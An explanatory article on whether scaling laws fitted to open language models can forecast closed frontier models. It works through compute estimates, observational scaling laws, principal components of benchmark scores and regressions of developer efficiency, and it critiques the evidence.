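# Do Scaling Laws Fitted on Open Models Predict Closed Frontier Models?

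## Scaling laws from controlled runs and from public models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation (compute) that the two together require. Researchers have fitted such formulas to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, since about 2020. Developers use them to plan an expensive training run from the results of cheaper ones. People outside the companies use them to forecast what future or undisclosed systems can do, but they have to rely on what the companies publish. An *open model* is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, and its developer usually states its size and often the amount of training text. Most *frontier models*, the most capable in existence at a given date, are *closed*, meaning that the developer offers access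 only through its own service and usually doesn't disclose size, data or compute. Forecasters therefore commonly fit a curve to open models from many developers and use it to predict how closed models perform.

Forecasters need to know whether scaling laws fitted on open models predict closed ones, because these laws are often their only quantitative way to assess systems whose developers disclose so little. Regulators need to know because a rule that takes effect at a given amount of training compute works only as well as compute predicts what a model can do.

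### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the usual way to estimate it from the number of parameters (here, the same as weights) and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

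Take Llama 2 7B, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give its size as 7 billion parameters and its training data as 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to

(7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) × 6 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

This covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on general text. It excludes *post-training*, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn the raw model into a product.

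Pre-training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan's team found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent reduction. Later versions of the law add a floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the floor. On logarithmic axes, L(C) − L∞ plotted against C is a straight line with slope −α. The same text calls the law a "local empirical model", because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

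Most people outside a laboratory care less about loss than about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark score cannot keep rising in a straight line because it stops at 100 percent. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Researchers usually straighten this curve by replacing the score p with its *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent and has no upper limit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits an earlier study by Owen with finding that this logistic form gives the most accurate link between scale and benchmark performance.

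The Llama 2 family is a useful example because all four sizes were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The scores below are the ones Touvron and colleagues report on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The values in the other columns are calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Llama 2 model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
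| 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 34B | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% | 0.52 |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 0.80 |

The log-odds rise by 0.98 over a tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the smallest and largest models predicts 52 percent for the 13B model, which is off by about three points, and 62 percent for the 34B model, which is off by less than one. Extending the line by another factor of ten in compute gives 86 percent. GPT-4, OpenAI's closed flagship of 2023, scored 86.4 percent on MMLU.

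The line's match with GPT-4 could be a successful prediction or a coincidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size or training compute, so we know GPT-4's vertical position on the plot but not its horizontal position.

MMLU is also one of the more predictable benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores depend on pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear law (after transformation) only 39 percent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely alter the trend.

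### Controlled laws: one developer, one recipe

A *controlled* scaling law is fitted to models that a team trains for the purpose, using one recipe and varying little except scale. In the classic example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fit the loss with the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, restates the set-up). They concluded from their fits that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, should do better for the same compute if trained on four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

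GPT-4 is the most commonly cited example of predictability at the frontier. OpenAI modeled loss as a function of compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, and fitted it to its own smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at any partial results, the team accurately predicted its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The team also used runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. These predictions were mostly accurate, but they excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest of the six difficulty groups.

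So a developer can extrapolate across four orders of magnitude. Why doesn't that settle the matter for everybody else?

OpenAI trained its small models "using the same methodology" as GPT-4 and describes a major effort to build training infrastructure that would behave predictably across scales, so the predictability was partly an engineering achievement. It doesn't show that runs from different laboratories would follow the same curve. The fitted constants in a loss law also transfer poorly between developers, because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the developer splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants therefore have no fundamental meaning. An outsider could not reuse OpenAI's curve even in principle, since the loss was measured on private code and the published plot gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

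In one well-known case, two laboratories also fitted scaling laws to controlled runs and reached contradictory conclusions. Kaplan's exponents imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's imply that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the conflict to choices of method, such as how long to warm up the learning rate and whether to retune settings at each scale. Another cause was that Kaplan's team left the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of both model size and compute, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines. Together these choices changed the advice on how to build a model, though none of them looks like a claim about how capability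 grows with compute.

The new experiments in the same 2026 paper show that a scaling law's accuracy can depend heavily on how thoroughly training settings are tuned. The paper fitted laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size produced no usable law, 64 produced a visible but imprecise one, and 256 produced an accurate one. Tuning is probably less of a concern for the much larger models that forecasters use, because sensitivity to settings fell with scale. The share of random settings that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

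Lourie and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities as long as the pre-training data is held fixed. Open and closed developers use different pre-training data, and this problem seems harder to overcome.

### Observational laws: whatever models exist

An *observational* scaling law takes models as it finds them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 publicly available base models from 21 families, where a *family* means models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe. Instead of tying each benchmark directly to compute, they put a small set of underlying capabilities in between:

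- capability of a model = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f
- log-odds of its score on a task = β × capability + α

The subscript f stands for the family and appears only in the upper line. The idea is that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but a given capability leads to the same task scores in any family. Capability here is a short list of numbers extracted from ordinary benchmark scores. Within most families, the main capability measure rose almost linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9.

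Fitting a scaling law across public model families requires no new training runs and provides many more data points than the three to five sizes in a typical family. But developers chose their own training recipes rather than having them assigned as in an experiment. Developers with more compute may also have better data or more experienced staff, and a fit cannot separate these advantages from the effect of compute. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), which estimates the effect of data mixtures from public models, states that coefficients obtained this way are associations and do not by themselves establish causation.

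For closed models, the difficulty is estimating θ_f and ν_f, the constants that describe how a family converts compute to capability. Ruan et al. can estimate them when a family has several members with known compute. When a family has no published compute, the forecaster has to use constants from another family. Some forecasters drop the family terms and fit one curve to all the models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this overlooks systematic differences between families and may reduce accuracy.

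The Llama 2 paper indicates the size of those differences. Llama 2 7B scores 45.3 percent on MMLU, while three other open models with about 7 billion parameters score lower: Llama 1 gets 35.1, MPT 26.8 and Falcon 26.2. The last two are barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Some of this is due to compute rather than efficiency. Llama 1 7B was trained on half as many tokens, and on the Llama 2 line half the compute would give about 38 percent, which explains about 7 of the 10 points between the two Llama models.

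### Three claims that tend to merge

"Scaling laws predict frontier models" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets cited for another.

*Scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others.* Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's results on simpler benchmarks to predict how it would do on tests of autonomous, multi-step tasks. They could not use its training compute because OpenAI had not released it. The July 2024 revision of the paper clarified that its predictions are based on benchmark metrics, not training FLOP, evidently because readers had missed this.

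*Compute predicts capability.* A forecaster who knows or guesses only the size of a training run needs this to hold. The same researchers tested it as a baseline, using raw FLOP across families to predict the larger models' performance on several tasks. This baseline extrapolated much worse than the capability measures did, probably, they said, because FLOP isn't comparable between families.

*Compute predicts the best score attainable.* *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a *capability boundary*, the score that about 98 percent of post-trained models at a given pre-training compute do not exceed. The boundary is fitted as an S-shaped function of log compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Such a boundary can be quite steady even when individual models score far below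 it, so it can show roughly how far a competent developer could get with a given amount of compute, but it cannot predict a particular model's score. Including compute moderately improved the boundary's accuracy. On later models, the average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

People also confuse *transfer* with *extrapolation*. A curve fitted on some developers' models transfers if it holds for a developer outside the sample, and extrapolates if it holds at more compute than any model in the sample used. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast was a very long extrapolation that involved no transfer. Zhang's team did nearly the opposite by fitting the boundary on earlier open models and checking it on later ones, within the range of compute that both periods covered. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models under the boundary stayed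 within two points of the target, but on mathematics newer models exceeded the boundary more often than they should have. This is decent evidence for transfer over time among open models. Predicting a closed frontier model from a curve fitted on open models usually requires both transfer and extrapolation, and if the forecast is wrong, the error alone doesn't show which one failed.

### The inference, premise by premise

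Written out in full, the step from open models to closed ones needs five things to be true.

1. Capabilities share a common structure. The few underlying abilities that account for differences between open models also account for differences between closed ones, so that a curve for one kind of skill carries information about the rest.
2. The efficiency of an unseen developer is predictable. Forecasters can say, with a usable margin of error, how much performance the closed developer gets from its compute. This is a moving target: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year.
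3. The closed model's compute is known and measures the same thing. Someone has a fair estimate of the FLOP, and it covers the same stages of training as the figures for the open models do.
4. Scores are comparable. A given percentage reflects the same ability whether the model is open or closed, with similar prompting and similar (ideally no) exposure to the test questions during training.
5. The curve holds beyond the fitted range. Scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", as Bengio and colleagues put it, and may break down at amounts of compute or data that nobody has yet tried.

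Not every forecast needs all of these premises. Predicting one of a closed model's scores from its other scores requires no compute estimate, so it doesn't need the premises about efficiency or compute. A capability boundary needs a weaker premise about efficiency, that the unseen developer isn't more efficient than nearly everyone in the sample. The ordinary forecast, which puts an estimate of a closed model's compute into a curve fitted on open models, needs every premise, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one failed. For example, a closed model would appear at the same point above the open curve whether its developer was unusually efficient or had used three times the compute that outsiders estimated.

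## Predicting one benchmark score from others

Forecasts that don't use compute depend mainly on the first premise, that the same few abilities underlie the scores of open and closed models. A forecaster runs the closed model on a few cheap, standard benchmarks and uses the results to predict its score on a harder or more expensive one. Ruan and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, and in 2024 they also tried it on GPT-4 and Claude 2, a closed model from Anthropic.

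### Reducing eight benchmarks to three numbers

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each of 77 open base models (models that have been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned) and a column for each of eight benchmarks. The benchmarks are MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K (school math word problems), ARC-C (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (resistance to popular falsehoods) and XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to, in several languages).

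*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, compresses such a table. It first subtracts each benchmark's average, so that only the differences between models remain. It then finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

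In this table, the first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues call the first component general capability, and it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Two things help make the first component so large. Training compute ranges from 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest model to 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B, a factor of almost 50,000, and over such a wide range the bigger model scores higher on nearly every benchmark. The team also didn't rescale the benchmarks before the analysis. HellaSwag scores run from 27 to 89 percent and TruthfulQA scores only from about 32 to 60, so HellaSwag contributes much more to the total variation. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't show that two models of similar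 size differ mainly in general capability.

### From components to a new score

Written out in full, the model has an equation for the standard benchmarks, followed by the two introduced earlier, for the harder task and for compute:

- B_i,m ≈ γ_i · S_m
- ln(Y_m / (1 − Y_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α
- S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

S_m is the list of three component values for model m. B_i,m is the model's score on standard benchmark i, Y_m is its score on the harder task that the forecaster wants to predict, and C_m is its training compute. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. (The published fits also let the floor of the S-curve shift a little, which most tasks didn't need.)

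Because γ, β and α are the same for every model family, a forecaster can estimate them on open models and apply them to a model whose compute is known only to its developer.

The equations also provide a common scale for comparing families. Within one family, the second and third equations combine into a straight line, log-odds = w_f log(C) + b_f. Ruan's team fitted this line to Llama 2, whose compute is known, and then solved it for C:

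log(C̄) = (β · S_m + α − b) / w

The result, C̄, is the *Llama-2-equivalent* compute of model m, the FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match m on the task.

The published formula for GSM8K, for the case where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a convenient example. GSM8K itself is not among the inputs here, because that would make the prediction trivial. With scores as fractions (70 percent is 0.70),

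log-odds = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

and on the Llama 2 line the same log-odds equal 2.04 log10(C̄) − 5.53, with C̄ in units of 10^21 FLOP. The last two columns below come from applying these formulas to the benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues list.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Predicted GSM8K score | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
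|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 16% | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 60% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 51% | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9% | 3.7 × 10^22 |

The compute estimates for the two Llama 2 models are close to the true values, as they should be. Qwen1.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs like a Llama 2 model with about three times its compute. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, performs like one with a tenth of its compute.

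A model's equivalent compute depends on the task, because β varies by task. For example, the published formulas give Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, about 1.3 × 10^24 Llama-2-equivalent FLOP on the word problems but only 8 × 10^22 on three-digit subtraction. The low figure comes from XWinograd, where Phi-2 scores 53 percent, barely above chance. XWinograd has by far the largest weight in the subtraction formula, 34.27, while Winogrande, a similar test in English, has a weight of −7.96. Resolving pronouns in several languages is unlikely to be what makes a model good at subtraction, so the weight presumably reflects a correlation among the small models in the fit. The formula would give misleading estimates for any developer whose models don't show the same correlation.

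### Tests on open models

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations on the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the other 30, the largest of which used 75 times as much. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called *emergent*, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at some scale: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute because too many models below the original cutoff were already near perfect.

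Testing dozens of models instead of a handful showed that the sudden jumps were steep but smooth S-curves. The components predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, often from models that did only slightly better than chance. The prediction didn't match the actual trend on another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks covers that skill.

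Training FLOP extrapolated much worse and also fitted the weaker models worse. For example, BLOOM was trained with more than twice the compute of Qwen1.5 7B, but the formula above puts it 42 points lower.

One exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where training FLOP predicted the average score reasonably well, although it mispredicted the Phi models. Averaging over many tasks may have removed some of the noise. Forecasters who use compute often predict an average or a composite index, so the poor results on single tasks may overstate how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

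Researchers can still adjust a method until it passes a held-out test. To guard against this, Ruan's team published its formulas and coefficients in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By September 1 they had collected 20 new open models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. Their predictions for GSM8K without written-out reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than predictions from FLOP.

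This check is the best evidence in the paper. At least one of the new models, Jamba, came from a developer with no model among the original 77. But all 20 new models were open, and the team had their scores on the standard benchmarks before making any prediction.

### The test on GPT-4 and Claude 2

To test predictions for closed models, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps instead of answering a single question. They recomputed the components on 27 instruction-tuned models, six of them closed, and found an even simpler structure, with three components covering about 98.6 percent of the variation. They then held out the top 10 percent of models on each benchmark and fitted the curve on the rest. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate,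 even though the models in the fit were weaker by more than 10 percent.

This is evidence that the link between scores on easy benchmarks and agent tasks continues smoothly up to the best closed models of 2023. But three predictions about two models are too few to estimate a margin of error.

The fits probably weren't limited to open models, either. The model list includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and Claude Instant, and the paper names none of them as held out. Including them would matter because HumanEval has the largest weight in the AgentBench formula. The best open model on the list scored 70 percent on HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77, and the two listed versions of GPT-4 scored 87 and 90. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was in the fit, predicting GPT-4 required less extrapolation than it would have from open models alone.

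The inputs were also less uniform than for open models. Apart from HumanEval, the closed models' scores came from their developers' own reports. Claude 2 had no HellaSwag or Winogrande score, and the team filled such gaps with estimates from the first component.

When the team held out 20 percent of the models on AgentBench instead of 10, the predictions were somewhat too low. They still got the general trend right, but underestimation is more worrying than overestimation for anyone using such forecasts to anticipate risks.

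The method also can't forecast a model's scores before the model is trained, because it needs the model's scores on the easier benchmarks. An earlier forecast would have to use the third equation, starting from the planned compute and the family's θ and ν. The GPT-4 test supports the second equation, but the third remains untested for closed models. The method can still save money, since agent tasks cost far more to run than multiple-choice questions, and it can flag a model whose agent scores are far from what its other scores imply.

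### Whether the components differ between base models

The first equation assumes that γ, the link between abilities and benchmark scores, is the same for every model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) examines this structure more closely in open models, using data on more than 1,500 models and six newer benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models, which makes correlations between scores hard to interpret. Mathematics and reasoning scores may rise together because one ability supports the other, or only because some models started from a stronger base.

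To separate the two explanations, the researchers grouped models by base model. They still assumed that abilities translate into benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, but they let the influence of one ability on another differ between base models. For versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, three abilities described the scores well. General reasoning influenced instruction following, which influenced advanced mathematics.

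Then they added two more base models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose principal components span a similar space. The second and third abilities stayed the same, but the first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

All six base models came from two developers and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. If the leading ability can change its meaning within such a narrow group, forecasters shouldn't assume it keeps its meaning in a closed model that costs hundreds of times more to train. But this was a single sensitivity check, and the two added groups were small.

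Jin and colleagues also tested whether instruction following affects mathematics scores. They fine-tuned three of the base models on roughly 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose noticeably. A mathematics benchmark may therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions. General reasoning depended mostly on pre-training, while instruction following was less closely related to training FLOP. A curve relating the two abilities can shift when a developer changes the fine-tuning, even if the base model does not change.

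Researchers also disagree on how many abilities underlie benchmark scores. An early study by Ilić found one factor that explained 85 percent of the variation in performance on two leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues found three that explained 82 percent on another set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* cites these conflicting results as a sign that such studies haven't met the preconditions for factor analysis, such as a sufficiently diverse set of tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the Ruan analysis with 32 benchmarks. Five components explained about 97 percent of the variation, but the researchers could not match them to clear topics such as reasoning or coding.

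The percentages in these studies are not strictly comparable, because some come from PCA and others from factor analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to a single test.

Studies do repeatedly find a large common factor in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, and one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. The paper notes that this may be a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. If so, a common factor makes it easy to predict scores on another typical benchmark but helps less with an unusual one, as with the phonetic symbols.

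### What the general factor leaves out in closed models

The eight benchmarks of 2024 are now of little use for comparing frontier models. GPT-4 scored 96 percent on ARC-C and 95 percent on HellaSwag in 2023, which left later models little room to improve. The Open LLM Leaderboard switched to the harder set that Jin's team used. In their September 2024 revision, Ruan and colleagues tested their method on three of those benchmarks, and it again predicted the performance of larger open models better than FLOP did.

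For closed models, the nearest successor is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which gives each AI model a single capability value, where Ruan uses three components, and gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark then converts a model's capability value into an expected score. The set of benchmarks keeps changing, and seven more had just begun to feed into the index in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

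A single general factor predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI cautions that some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. The wide range of compute also increases the agreement in Ruan's data. The general factor is less useful for predicting how a new model will compare with its contemporaries, which is what forecasters usually want to know.

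Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains after the general factor. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the nearest neighbors in the data. The first component again gave positive weights to the main benchmarks, but it captured only about half the variance, compared with nearly 80 percent in Ruan's table. A second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

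Models rank high on the second component if they do well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly on video, visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranked models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Agent tasks seemed predictable from general benchmarks when Ruan's team tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 on them, but later models from the same two companies diverge on these tasks.

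The Epoch analysis offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark data would look much the same in either world. The analysis calls the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics.

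In a deep world, a relation between benchmarks fitted on open models should also hold for closed ones, but in a contingent world it holds only as long as closed developers divide their effort among skills in roughly the same way as open ones. The ECI doesn't capture such a difference in priorities, because two models with the same index value have the same expected score on any given benchmark. If the second component is real, a Claude model and a GPT model with equal ECI values would tend to fall on opposite sides of the expected score on computer-use tasks.

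## How much performance different developers get from the same compute

A forecaster who has only an estimate of a closed model's training compute also needs to know how well its developer turns compute into performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure this. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open, and estimates how much of each model's score came from compute, release date and developer. Developers differ a lot in the performance they get from the same compute, so a curve fitted on open models may need substantial adjustment before it is applied to a closed one. The data provide far more information about open developers than about closed ones.

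### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question. Mertens and colleagues rescaled them so that random guessing counts as zero, then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(compute) + δ_period + ν_developer + ε

Here y is the rescaled score. The term δ shifts every model in a release period up or down by the same amount, and ν does the same for every model from one developer. The term ε is the part of a model's score that its compute, date and developer don't explain. Ruan and colleagues gave each model family its own slope, but here all developers share the slope β_c and differ only in how far they are above or below the common line.

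Ten major developers have their own ν. The rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline.

Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 770 leaderboard models with a known amount of training text derive from only 211 base models, and a fine-tuned version usually has the same compute figure as its base. For closed models, the team used scores from the makers of MMLU-Pro, some of which the models' developers had reported. Where developers had disclosed no size or token count, the team used estimates from the *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai.

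The estimated slope is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192, so a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Models released after mid-2024 did as well as models from the first year of the sample would have done with 7.5 times the compute. The regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024, since the coefficient is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last.

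Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in scores using a *Shapley decomposition*, which adds the explanatory factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation, developer and release period together explained another 21 percent, and 47 percent remained unexplained. Among the major developers alone, compute explained 45 percent.

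### Compute multipliers

Coefficients in log-odds are hard to interpret, so the paper converts them to multipliers on compute. The conversion asks how much extra compute would raise a score as much as the developer effect does. If M is the multiplier, then β_c · log₁₀(M) = ν, and so

M = 10^(ν / β_c).

Meta's coefficient, for example, is 0.535. Dividing it by the slope, 0.789, gives 0.678, and 10^0.678 is about 4.8, so Meta gets as much performance from its compute as the baseline group would from nearly five times as much. The ranges below come from shifting each coefficient up and down by 1.96 standard errors while holding the slope fixed.

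| Developer | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplier | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 | 0.2 to 390 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
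| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

Forecasters who start from a curve fitted on Llama models will care more about OpenAI's efficiency relative to Meta's. The two companies' coefficients differ by 0.27, which makes OpenAI about 2.2 times as efficient as Meta. By the same calculation, Microsoft is almost six times as efficient as OpenAI.

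The top and bottom of this table both look strange, and the way the paper counts compute probably has something to do with it. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is in the data at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, and 10^21.4 FLOP can only cover the retraining. The larger model's compute counts for nothing, so the small one looks spectacularly efficient. (Training on another model's outputs has a similar effect, since nobody adds the teacher's compute to the student's.)

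DeepSeek's last place is more surprising, because the Chinese company became famous for getting strong performance from little compute. The paper enters DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for any given token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the 6-FLOP rule gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.8, if one counts all the parameters, and 3.3 × 10^24 if one counts only those in use. The lower figure is right, because unused parameters require no arithmetic. It also agrees with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. So the regression seems to overstate V3's compute by a factor of 18, which makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. How much this lowers DeepSeek's average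 depends on how many of its other models have the same problem.

### Why the closed developers' efficiency is so uncertain

OpenAI's multiplier is estimated at about 10, but its range, from 0.2 to about 550, is too wide to be useful. At the low end, OpenAI would need five times the compute of a small developer to get the same score, and at the high end it would need less than a five-hundredth. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are just as useless. None of the three coefficients differs significantly from zero.

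Closed developers' models are nearly all very large, while the baseline developers' models are small. Because almost no baseline model is comparable in size to OpenAI's, the regression can't separate how much of OpenAI's performance comes from its methods and how much from compute. It has to extend the common slope across the gap and attribute the remaining difference to OpenAI's methods, so any error in the slope has a larger effect the wider the gap is.

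The standard errors fit this explanation. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they are 3.5 to 3.9 times the standard error of the slope, about what we would expect if their models used three or four orders of magnitude more compute than the baseline models and only the slope were uncertain. In that case, the ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because they hold the slope fixed. If the true slope is one standard error lower, at about 0.60, OpenAI's coefficient rises to roughly 1.50 and its multiplier to over 300. If it is one standard error higher, the multiplier drops to about 1.3.

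The narrow ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft come from how the paper calculates its standard errors. Mertens and colleagues cluster them by developer, which treats all of a company's models as one batch of related data. But the regression also gives each major company its own coefficient, which fits the batch's average exactly. The estimated noise in that average is then zero, even if the company has only a handful of models. The same flaw affects the closed developers, so their true ranges are probably wider still.

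xAI has the highest multiplier of the three closed developers, yet Epoch AI considers its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models "probably also inefficient for their size". The regression's range of 0.2 to 950 is too wide to support or contradict that view.

### Differences between models from the same developer

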